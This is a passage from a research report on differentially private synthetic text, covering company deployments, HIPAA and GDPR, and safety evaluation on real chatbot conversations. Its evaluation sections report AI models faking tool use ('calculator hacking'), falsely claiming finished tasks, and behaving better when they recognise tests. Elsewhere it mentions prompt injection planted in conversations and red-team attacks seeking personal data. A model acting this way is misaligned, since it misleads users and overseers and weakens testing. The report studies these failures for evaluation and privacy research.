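Long records of work are the hardest to replace with synthetic data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes models that can take in a million tokens at once, while most experiments with DP text generation stop at a few hundred. If each real record yields five synthetic tokens, a synthetic work log of 100,000 tokens would use up 20,000 real records. With DP fine-tuning, the difficulty is the privacy unit. A real log of that length fills 98 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so ε = 2 per sequence becomes ε = 196 for the whole log by simple addition. A synthetic log also has to make sense from beginning to end, and even a synthetic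 discharge note, which is much shorter, can contain contradictions about a patient's drugs.

Developers already have another source of such records. *Kimi K2* attributes much of its model's skill as an agent to large-scale synthetic data and to practice in real and simulated environments, where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Private records could still help by showing which tasks people do. A data holder could release short synthetic task descriptions under DP, and the developer could build practice environments from them. For complete examples of expert work, paying consenting experts to record their work is more promising than reproducing private logs under DP.

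## Company deployments, expert views and the law on release

Companies with millions of users have started to use DP to learn from short private messages and requests. In most documented uses, a company studies its own users' text and keeps the results, so a hospital group that wants to give synthetic notes to an outside AI developer has few examples to follow. It must also find out whether the law still treats those notes as its patients' personal data.

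### Uses inside companies

Apple wanted its software to summarise emails better, but it does not collect its users' emails. In 2025 it described a method much like private evolution, in which users' own devices do the voting:

1. A language model writes a large set of emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
2. Apple converts each one into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
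3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, so Apple learns which synthetic emails are popular overall but not which one any device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular emails to train or test its models, or writes variations, such as an invitation to play soccer, for another round.

The real emails never leave the device. Apple uses the same noise system to find popular requests for custom emoji, and says that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. But in its account, Apple does not give ε or say whether the guarantee covers one answer or everything a device sends over several months. Since privacy losses add up, outsiders can't calculate how well the method protects someone who takes part repeatedly.

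Google uses synthetic text to improve Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) describe how large models rewrite public web text as phone conversations, or invent conversations from scratch, without using private data. Small keyboard models first trained on this text predicted the next word 22.8% more accurately, in relative terms, than models first trained on ordinary web text. Further training on users' real typing, under DP, still improved them significantly.

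The second stage helps train a larger model that proofreads messages and is too big to train on phones. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) puts the reliable limit for private training on phones at 10 million parameters, well below the 100 million that Ponomareva and colleagues give. Google trains small models on users' phones under DP, uses them to identify which synthetic sentences most resemble real typing, and gives those sentences more weight when training the proofreader. The privacy unit for Gboard's small models is the user, but Xu and Zhang give no ε.

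Google has also used DP synthetic text to train a safety classifier for phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced Google's system for labelling Recorder transcripts, which produces counts rather than synthetic text. Slides from a talk at a USENIX (2026) conference give an ε of 1 per user for the step that discovers the labels.

Microsoft researchers helped develop both DP fine-tuning for text and private evolution, and tested DP fine-tuning on feedback from Microsoft customers. However, there seems to be no public account of a Microsoft product that relies on DP synthetic text. Microsoft's overview of the research describes only experiments, and says that the methods are limited to fairly short passages.

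### Releases to outsiders

There appears to be no documented case of a company or hospital giving outsiders a DP synthetic text corpus made from its private records. Some may have done so under confidential contracts, but the hospital group could not study those cases.

The public examples are tables. In December 2022, Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, announced a DP synthetic dataset about human trafficking. They have now released four, according to Ravn's *Towards synthetic data justice for development* (2025). One represents more than 206,000 victims and survivors. Its columns include gender, age group, citizenship, country of exploitation and the traffickers' means of control, according to beSpacific's *Human trafficking*. IOM says another describes the relationships between victims and perpetrators. It hopes other humanitarian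 organisations will adopt the technique. Israel has also released a synthetic table of live births.

These releases show that organisations will publish DP synthetic data about very sensitive subjects. But a table with a few fixed columns is much easier to protect and check than a clinical note. The table's publisher can compare the important totals with the real ones, and can also list every permitted value in advance, which is impossible for the free text a doctor might write.

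### Urania

Google has published summaries of private conversations using Urania, its DP counterpart to Anthropic's Clio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, set out the method:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding.
2. A DP clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. The software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
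3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that seem too small.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes a summary of the group from those keywords alone.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use part of the privacy budget, and the total ε is the sum of the three parts. Because each conversation is in only one group, having more groups doesn't increase the budget needed to count keywords. Step 5 uses none of the budget, since the model that writes the summary is never given a conversation. This also blocks an attack on Clio in which someone plants a conversation containing instructions for the summarising model.

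The proof takes the list of keywords as given. Google can build the list from public conversations without any privacy loss, but these may not cover the subjects its own users discuss. If it builds the list from private conversations, that step needs its own DP protection and adds to the total privacy loss.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, compare their framework, Urania, with a simplified version of Clio without DP. Stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less precise groups, so the summaries covered fewer topics. In one comparison, language models acting as judges still preferred Urania's summaries up to 70% of the time, perhaps because summaries built from common keywords are more focused. That preference doesn't show that Urania's summaries describe the conversations more accurately.

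Knop and Liu also tried to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. Their attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without DP, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. This is weak evidence that Urania protects privacy, because the attack barely worked even without DP. A much stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues did recover some diseases from Urania at an ε of 25.

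In 2026, Google used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, its chatbot (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). The researchers published titles and statistics for about 800 groups, such as people designing restaurant menus or adding themselves to football broadcasts. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends asked for images that included people. Users named Rembrandt more often than any other artist. The researchers say they did not look at any image or individual prompt.

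The whole study had an ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0. At that level, an attacker who is 50% sure that a conversation was in the data can become at most 51% sure. Random sampling helps make such a low ε possible. For example, if each conversation had a 1% chance of being selected, analyzing the selected conversations with ε = 1.6 would give an overall ε of about 0.04. The privacy unit is one conversation, and ε adds up across conversations, so someone with 50 eligible conversations would have an ε of 2. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests in different categories.

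The guarantees that companies have disclosed cover quite different things:

| Use | What comes out | Privacy unit | ε in the published account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, email | Popularity of synthetic emails | Not given | Not given |
| Google, Gboard | Small models that score synthetic text | User | Not given |
| Google, Recorder | Counts of labels | User | 1, for discovering labels |
| Google, Gemini images | Group summaries and statistics | Conversation | At most 0.04 |

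One proposed remedy for the gaps is a public registry of DP deployments. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a study in which 16 people who build or evaluate DP systems tried such a registry.

A developer can learn from summaries what people use a chatbot for, but summaries contain no requests to train a model on and no conversations to test it with. They also show little about which facts occur together. A hospital's summaries might list common symptoms and tests without showing which tests doctors order for which symptoms.

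*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem by turning text into a DP synthetic table. An analyst first writes the questions the data should answer. A model identifies the facts those questions need, such as symptom and test, and sorts each real record into categories. The software then releases an artificial table with similar combinations of categories. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, its answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method. It did badly on questions about long conversations that kept changing subject. The hospital group could support research with such a table without generating any notes, as long as it knew the researchers' questions beforehand.

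### What data experts think

Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich (2024), in *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?*, interviewed 17 people in the United States who work with data, including economists, a professor of medicine, a clinical psychologist, education and policy researchers, and engineers. Each participant saw a made-up medical table next to a DP synthetic version, with charts comparing the two.

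Most participants did not use DP synthetic data and would consider it only as a last resort. Fourteen were sceptical of existing DP methods, and fourteen wanted to check results against the real data. Thirteen nevertheless saw a need for data with DP protection. They liked the idea of using it to test software on realistic records, share data with small laboratories and let other scientists reproduce published findings.

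The participants' main worry was that noise would lead researchers to wrong conclusions. One pointed out that outliers can be the most important patients in a drug trial. Others worried about errors in data on minority groups or in the relationships between variables, which economists often need to measure precisely. One participant asked whether privacy for a million people would be worth it if a drug turned out worse and three people died as a result. Some also feared that organisations would use DP to rubber-stamp access to sensitive data without applying it carefully.

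Checking every result against the real records is difficult. One economist, who had spent ten years operating a validation server, which runs researchers' programs on confidential data and returns the results, doubted that such servers would solve the problem. The economist also described adoption as a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody will publish work based on DP synthetic data until others do.

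Rosenblatt and colleagues make three proposals:

- Researchers who develop DP methods should test them on at least one real use that a partner organisation has reviewed, since tidy public benchmarks lack the missing values and rare cases of real data.
- Organisations that use DP synthetic data should publish the standards of evidence they expect from it.
- Data holders should give access in stages, like a driving licence. A researcher would start with highly private but less accurate data, and could earn access to more accurate data by handling it safely and getting promising results.

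The third proposal would suit the hospital group well. A developer could build its software on synthetic notes, then test the finished model on real notes inside the hospital's secure environment.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common these views are, and the participants judged a table rather than text. An AI developer may also worry less about small statistical errors than an economist does. But one engineer described a problem much closer to the hospital's. At a start-up, the engineer had used language models without DP to make synthetic data from conversations that contained financially incriminating details. The engineer later thought the company should have protected them.

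*We are not Future-ready* (2025), a later study, found similar doubts among AI developers in Europe. They talked a lot about synthetic data, but raised as many concerns about whether it protects privacy as hopes for it. They often saw more advanced privacy methods as expensive, slow or damaging to a model's usefulness. Ponomareva and colleagues, who favour DP synthetic data, accept that its adoption is "not yet wide" and that experts still disagree about it.

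### US health privacy rules

In the United States, the hospital group's first question is whether its synthetic notes count as de-identified under HIPAA. The Safe Harbor method is hard to apply because synthetic notes contain realistic names and dates that may or may not belong to real people. HIPAA's other method, expert determination, is more suitable. It requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of the recipient identifying someone is "very small", even if the recipient combines the notes with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the reasons.

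A DP guarantee and a careful audit would be useful evidence for that expert. But HIPAA does not mention DP, and the US health department says in its guidance that no single number defines a very small risk in every case. So an expert could reasonably accept a patient-level ε of 3 for one corpus and reject a note-level ε of 1 for another.

Generating the notes is a use of patients' records. HIPAA lets a hospital use its records to create de-identified data without asking each patient. An outside company that does this work for the hospital needs permission in its contract. Until the notes meet one of the two standards, the hospital has to protect them like any other patient record. Once they do, HIPAA no longer restricts them, so if the group wants to forbid attempts to identify patients, its agreement with the developer has to include that ban.

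The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226) in March 2025. The guidelines are not law, and they set no value of ε that makes a release safe. They describe DP as a pyramid with ε and the privacy unit at the top. These mean little unless the layers below are sound, including the algorithm, the software, the security of the original data and the way the organisation collected it. For example, a hospital that reports ε = 1 but leaves the real notes on an unsecured server has not protected its patients.

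### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. Like US law, the GDPR sets no threshold for ε. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) says that the GDPR's application to synthetic data "lacks clarity".

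The GDPR applies while a European hospital is making the corpus, because reading, sorting and training on real notes are processing of personal data. The hospital would need a legal basis for this work, plus one of the extra justifications the GDPR requires for health data, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. It would also have to tell patients how it uses their records. These duties apply even if the finished corpus is anonymous.

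In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in an opinion on AI models that regulators should not assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators should judge each case separately, looking at how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether it used methods such as DP, and how well the model resists attacks.

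The opinion concerns models rather than collections of text, but it is directly relevant to a fine-tuned generator. The hospital group could find that its synthetic corpus is anonymous but the generator is not, since the generator usually leaks more information than the corpus. The group would then have to delete the generator or keep protecting it as personal data.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court considered what counts as personal data in case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money when Banco Popular collapsed. It replaced their names with codes that only it could match to the names, then sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor said the agency should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

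The court held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them, and may be anonymous to a recipient with no realistic way to identify the writers. But the duty to tell the writers who would receive their data depended on whether the agency could identify them, which it could, and not on whether Deloitte could.

Unlike coded comments, a synthetic corpus has no key linking each text to a person. The reasoning still suggests that the same synthetic notes could be anonymous to an AI developer but personal data to the hospital, which holds the originals. The hospital might then have to name the developer to its patients. The reasoning also favours giving the corpus to one developer under contract over publishing it, because relatives, employers and neighbours who know a lot about particular patients can read a public corpus.

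In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't realistically identify the person, even if someone else can. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's ruling and would weaken protection. Data holders should check the current law before relying on either position.

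A separate law, the European Health Data Space, entered into force in 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health records for research apply from 2029. They will let approved users train and test algorithms on health data inside secure environments, which could reduce the need for synthetic notes.

### Can a DP corpus count as anonymous?

Ponomareva and colleagues say that with suitable DP settings and audits, DP synthetic data "can be treated as fully anonymous". The DP limit supports their view because it holds no matter what else an attacker knows, which makes it stronger evidence of anonymity than removing names.

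Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall, who work on legal questions for the European project SYNTHIA, reach a more cautious conclusion. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview, Vallevik says that synthetic data can very often be anonymous, depending on how an organisation generates it and who has access to other information. They propose judging the risk by an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. For example, an attack that requires every other patient's notes is usually not a realistic threat. They add that the lack of clear thresholds makes institutions reluctant to share data.

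Under this approach, a corpus with a fairly large ε can be acceptable if realistic attacks fail. The approach also gives up part of DP's appeal, because a judgement about realistic attackers can become outdated. In 2018, few hospitals would have worried that an AI agent could, for a few dollars, search the web for a patient's identity. The hospital group would need to repeat its assessment as models improve, but it can't take back a corpus it has already published.

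Some objections also remain even when ε is low, such as the weak protection for relatives whose illnesses appear in other patients' files. A generator could also produce a note with a real person's name and address and a false HIV diagnosis. DP doesn't prevent this, because the name could come from public text. But European regulators have long held that information about a person can be personal data even if it is untrue. Removing names before generation and searching the output for them afterwards would reduce this risk.

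The case against release is much stronger for synthetic data made without DP. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* cites a review of 92 papers on synthetic data, of which 78 listed privacy as a purpose but only 39 measured it. A regulator can therefore infer very little about privacy from the word "synthetic". The hospital group would have a much better case for release with a patient-level DP guarantee, an independent audit, and a contract that limits who receives the notes and bans attempts to identify anyone.

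## Safety evaluation on user conversations

Companies that run chatbots face much the same choice as the hospital group, because outside safety evaluators would like to use their customers' conversations. Evaluators try to estimate, preferably before a model's release, how often it will misbehave, for example by lying to users or helping with violence. Most tests use prompts written for the purpose, or real prompts chosen because they caused trouble before.

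A random sample of real conversations can reveal failures that written tests miss, because written tests mainly find the failures someone thought to look for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. One example is "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

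Real conversations also show how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts about sexual content, but only 0.11% of its replies to actual users contained disallowed sexual content.

The other advantage is that models are less likely to suspect a test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected alignment test results. The problem can grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experimental model that mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in a training run and 20.6% late in it.

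### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to test unreleased models on real conversations, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after software has removed account details and other identifying information.
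2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Have another model check each reply for 20 known kinds, and use the results to forecast how common each will be.
6. After release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates with the forecasts.

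The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover all ChatGPT use.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's difficult prompts.

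Deployment Simulation did less well against a simple forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers had improved their software after GPT-5.4's release, but they finalised these forecasts before looking at the results.

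To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools worked, caused more of the error than the choice of prompts did. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one example on average and none 37% of the time. Evaluators need other methods, such as adversarial prompts, for rarer failures.

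The replayed conversations did not look like tests. The table shows three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test. The last two columns cover tests for scheming (secretly working against its developers or users) and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task).

| Measure | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
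| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how others will check or score it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools. Williams and colleagues tried simulating them with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second model to imitate the tools' responses. A third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

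### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators generally can't repeat this work, because companies can't hand over private conversations. OpenAI's researchers therefore tested whether WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, could replace private ones.

Researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often the models would misbehave. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps to reveal whether it meant to deceive. Without that reasoning, the average error on behaviours such as lying rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold,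 a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat would also have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the right rate. This is a good result for conversations that were two or three years old. Because anyone can use WildChat, they could compare 15 models from four companies on the same prompts, which no company could do with private conversations.

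WildChat worked much less well for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. Around 67% of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

### Consent and personal information in WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement about how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then confirm in a second window that the data might be published. Software removed names, phone numbers and other identifiers in ten languages. The researchers replaced each IP address with a code, but warned that the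 codes could still link one person's conversations to each other.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes doing this, even for users who seemed to have several internet addresses, though the researchers did not try to identify anyone.

The software missed a lot of personal information. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a different detector on a sample of the conversations and found possible personal information in more than 70% of the queries. Most of it was names of people and organisations, and many of the people may be fictional, because WildChat contains so many stories. But they also found a real passport number, email addresses and access keys for online services. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive subjects that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

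Some users pasted private emails and text messages, and their consent can't cover the other people involved. A company that published its own users' conversations would have the same problem on a larger scale, and it wouldn't have the two agreements.

WildChat's users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of WildChat's English conversations involved writing fiction, much of it by a small number of heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks over six months in 2024, and from 32% to 17% of WildChat tasks over a longer period. Later WildChat data also includes many near-identical prompts that appear to come from automated programs.

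### Could a DP corpus close the gap?

A chatbot company could generate DP synthetic conversations from recent traffic and give them to outside evaluators. These conversations would be newer than those in WildChat and have a formal privacy guarantee, and evaluators could replay them through any company's model. No published study appears to have tested whether such conversations predict how often a model misbehaves after release.

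In the closest work, Yu and colleagues studied synthetic requests for training models rather than evaluating them. They used only single requests in English, without the assistants' replies. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concerns training, using data about which of two replies is better. Researchers already use synthetic conversations to test models in mental health, according to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026). But such tests examine how models behave under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common that behaviour is in real use.

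For ordinary chat, WildChat's average error is only about 1.4 times that of private data, so a DP corpus would have to be quite accurate to improve on it. There is more room for improvement with agents, but their sessions are the hardest to synthesise because they are long and depend on outside files. An evaluator with only synthetic text would also lack the original code and tool responses that made OpenAI's simulations realistic.

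The privacy unit should be the user, since one person may discuss the same illness or dispute in many conversations. The company would then have to cap the number of conversations from each user, which changes the mix of subjects. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that writing stories was the most common task in a random sample, but asking for explanations was the most common when they took only one conversation per IP address. An evaluator who wants the rate per message would have to correct for the cap, perhaps by giving more weight to the kinds of conversation that heavy users have.

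Length is another difficulty. The average WildChat conversation is about 1,900 tokens long, while most experiments with DP text stop at a few hundred. The company could release only opening messages, but evaluators would then miss failures that develop over a long conversation, such as the chatbot encouraging a lonely user to depend on it.

The synthetic conversations must also look real. Contradictions or odd phrasing might lead a model to label a conversation as a test, even if a person would not. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that tool errors and other surprises can make models mention being tested, even in real use. Williams and colleagues found that a model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Evaluators could run the same check on the DP corpus, and a much higher figure would make its results hard to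 trust. If the company published the corpus, future models might also train on it and learn to recognise it.

### How a missing topic distorts the estimate

Rates of misbehaviour can depend heavily on a few unusual subjects, the ones DP is most likely to remove. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies. If 100 of every 100,000 messages concerned one rare topic, such as home-made weapons, and the model gave harmful replies to 10% of them, that topic would account for 10 of the 16 harmful replies.

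If the synthetic corpus has no messages on this topic, the evaluator will estimate a rate of six in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 and worse than WildChat's average error. Generating more synthetic conversations wouldn't help, because the estimate would still converge on the wrong rate. If the generator writes about the topic three times too often, as Yue and colleagues' generator did with one of their planted subjects, the estimate will be 36 in 100,000, or 2.25 times too high.

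The gap could also hide a change between models. Suppose a new model gives harmful replies to 40% of messages on the rare topic and is otherwise the same. The true rate rises from 16 to 46, but the evaluator measures 6 for both models and reports no change.

The company could reduce this error by publishing noisy counts of how many users raise each topic. If the corpus had half as many messages on a topic as it should, the evaluator could count each one twice. But reweighting can't correct for a topic with no messages, or for one that nobody thought to count.

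Some methods remove rare subjects on purpose. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds to DP a guarantee that, with high probability, no synthetic text will be close in meaning to a real text that has few others like it. Ordinary DP doesn't rule out such a resemblance, so this guarantee would reassure a user with an unusual problem, but it would make the corpus less suitable for estimating rates. The method also assumes that each user has only one text.

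### An experiment to settle the question

A company with its own chatbot could test the idea when it next releases a model. It would prepare several sets of 200,000 conversations, all ending with a user's message:

- real conversations from the most recent weeks;
- DP synthetic conversations made from the same period's traffic, with separate sets at ε = 1, 3 and 10 per user;
- synthetic conversations made with the same generator but without DP, which would stay inside the company;
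- conversations from WildChat.

The company would replay every set through the unreleased model, with the same tools and settings, and use the same automated checks to count each kind of misbehaviour. It would publish its forecasts before release, then compare them with the rates in real use over the following weeks. The comparison should also include a forecast that the rates will not change, because Deployment Simulation was not more accurate than that forecast overall.

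Any error on the real conversations would come from the simulation itself, any extra error on the synthetic set without DP would come from the generator, and any further error on the DP sets would come from the privacy protection. The researchers could also choose topics raised by one user in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and check which appeared in each synthetic set.

One release would probably not be enough to distinguish an average error of 1.75 from one of 2.44, and the researchers might need several, because they have only 20 behaviours to compare and the counts vary by chance. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, 200,000 prompts will produce about 20 examples, and that number will typically vary by about 22%. A DP corpus with an error reliably below 2.44 would be better than what outside evaluators have now. If its error were close to 1.75, they would have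 little need for the real conversations, at least for ordinary chat.

Researchers outside the companies could start with a simpler version by treating WildChat as private, generating a DP copy of it, and replaying both through an open model. This would show how much the rates change when DP text replaces real text, but not how well either set predicts behaviour in real use. The generator should be a model that was not trained on WildChat, or the copy may look better than it should.

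### The cost of repeated releases

User conversations change quickly. For a typical behaviour in the OpenAI study, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, although product updates may have caused some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent data available, which would require a new DP corpus for each model.

OpenAI released the study's four models within about seven months. If it had made a corpus for each model at ε = 3 per user, the total ε for someone who used ChatGPT throughout would be 12 by simple addition, or about 6.7 by an exact calculation for Gaussian noise at a total δ of 0.00001. The best attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether that person's conversations were used would rise from 64% after one release to 76% after four.

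A company with enough users can largely avoid this problem by dividing them at random into groups and using a different group for each corpus. With four groups, each person's ε would stay at 3, but each corpus would draw on only a quarter of the users, so more of the rare topics would disappear. A topic raised by one in 100,000 users would still have about 250 users in each group at a service with 100 million users, but only two or three at a service with 1 million.

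Evaluators can also replay an old corpus through any number of new models without using more of the privacy budget. WildChat's results suggest that old conversations remain useful for years in ordinary chat, so a company might make a new corpus once a year and accept somewhat larger errors in between. For agents, whose tools and tasks are changing much faster, a year-old corpus would probably be a poor guide.

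## Red-team prompts and unsafe content

Ordinary conversations mostly show a model's accidental failures, so developers also use red teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Red-team data includes the prompts, the model's replies and often a rating of how harmful the replies were. Companies also collect unsafe content from real use, such as threats or requests for help with a crime. Outside researchers would like both kinds of data to train safety filters and to test whether new models resist the same attacks.

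### Personal information in attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks that 324 US crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models. In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with a model, picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated the attack's success at the end.

Testers may type in their own personal details. Anthropic warned its workers not to, but some transcripts contained addresses, phone numbers or social security numbers, which came from the worker, the model or both. The published data also gives each worker a code number, so a reader can collect everything one person wrote.

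Prompts can also name other people, for example when a user asks a chatbot to help track down a former partner. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) used 25,000 red-team prompts to request 70 kinds of personal detail about 50 people.

If such an attack works, the model's reply may contain personal text memorised in training. In Anthropic's data, 916 attacks tried to obtain personal information. Ganguli and colleagues found that the model had invented some of the addresses it gave, but they could not easily check whether social security or driving licence numbers were real. They removed every conversation that matched a list of patterns for personal information.

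### Google's safety classifier

The clearest documented use of DP synthesis on unsafe content is a Google safety classifier, which Kurakin and Ponomareva described in May 2024. The classifier checks the responses of a language model that runs on phones for inappropriate content. Google fine-tuned a generator on real unsafe content with DP-SGD, sampled synthetic examples from it, and trained the classifier on those.

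Google wanted to prevent the classifier's outputs from revealing anything about the users whose content it was trained on. An attacker might try several versions of a message and notice that the classifier was unusually confident about one of them. Training the classifier directly under DP would also have limited this risk, but with synthetic examples, engineers could filter the training data, add variations and mix it with other data.

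Google did not publish the ε, the privacy unit, the number of examples or the classifier's accuracy. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the method protects someone who sent many unsafe messages, or how much unsafe content the classifier misses because of the noise. The results on film reviews are a poor guide, since people who write unsafe content often try to disguise it. Kurakin and Ponomareva suggest that other organisations could use the method to share sensitive data with outside researchers, but Google does not appear to have shared this corpus.

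There seems to be no public account of a second safety classifier trained on DP synthetic text. In August 2026, Meta (2026) described Scam Alert, which looks for scams in WhatsApp messages on the user's own phone. Meta uses DP to count warnings and what users did next, but it relies partly on real messages to improve accuracy. Users who mark a chat as trusted can choose to share the last five messages they received, which other people wrote. Google also refines its Android scam detector with real messages that users have flagged, according to The Stack, a technology news site. A DP synthetic corpus could give the senders some protection in both cases, but neither company is known to use one.

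### Too few testers

About 50 of Anthropic's workers wrote roughly 80% of the red-team attacks, an average of about 620 each. The other workers averaged 28. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a single template, changing only a word or two.

Suppose Anthropic wanted to publish the number of attacks that sought personal information, protecting each worker at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. It would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 times the largest number of attacks that one worker could contribute to the count. The table shows the effect of different limits on each worker's attacks, assuming that every worker wrote at least ten attacks and that all workers sought personal information equally often.

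| What the guarantee protects | Attacks used | Attacks seeking personal information | Standard deviation of the noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each attack | 38,961 | 916 | 3.7 |
| Each worker, no cap | 38,961 | 916 | At least 2,300 |
| Each worker, cap of 10 attacks | 3,240 | About 76 | 37 |
| Each worker, cap of 1 attack | 324 | About 8 | 3.7 |

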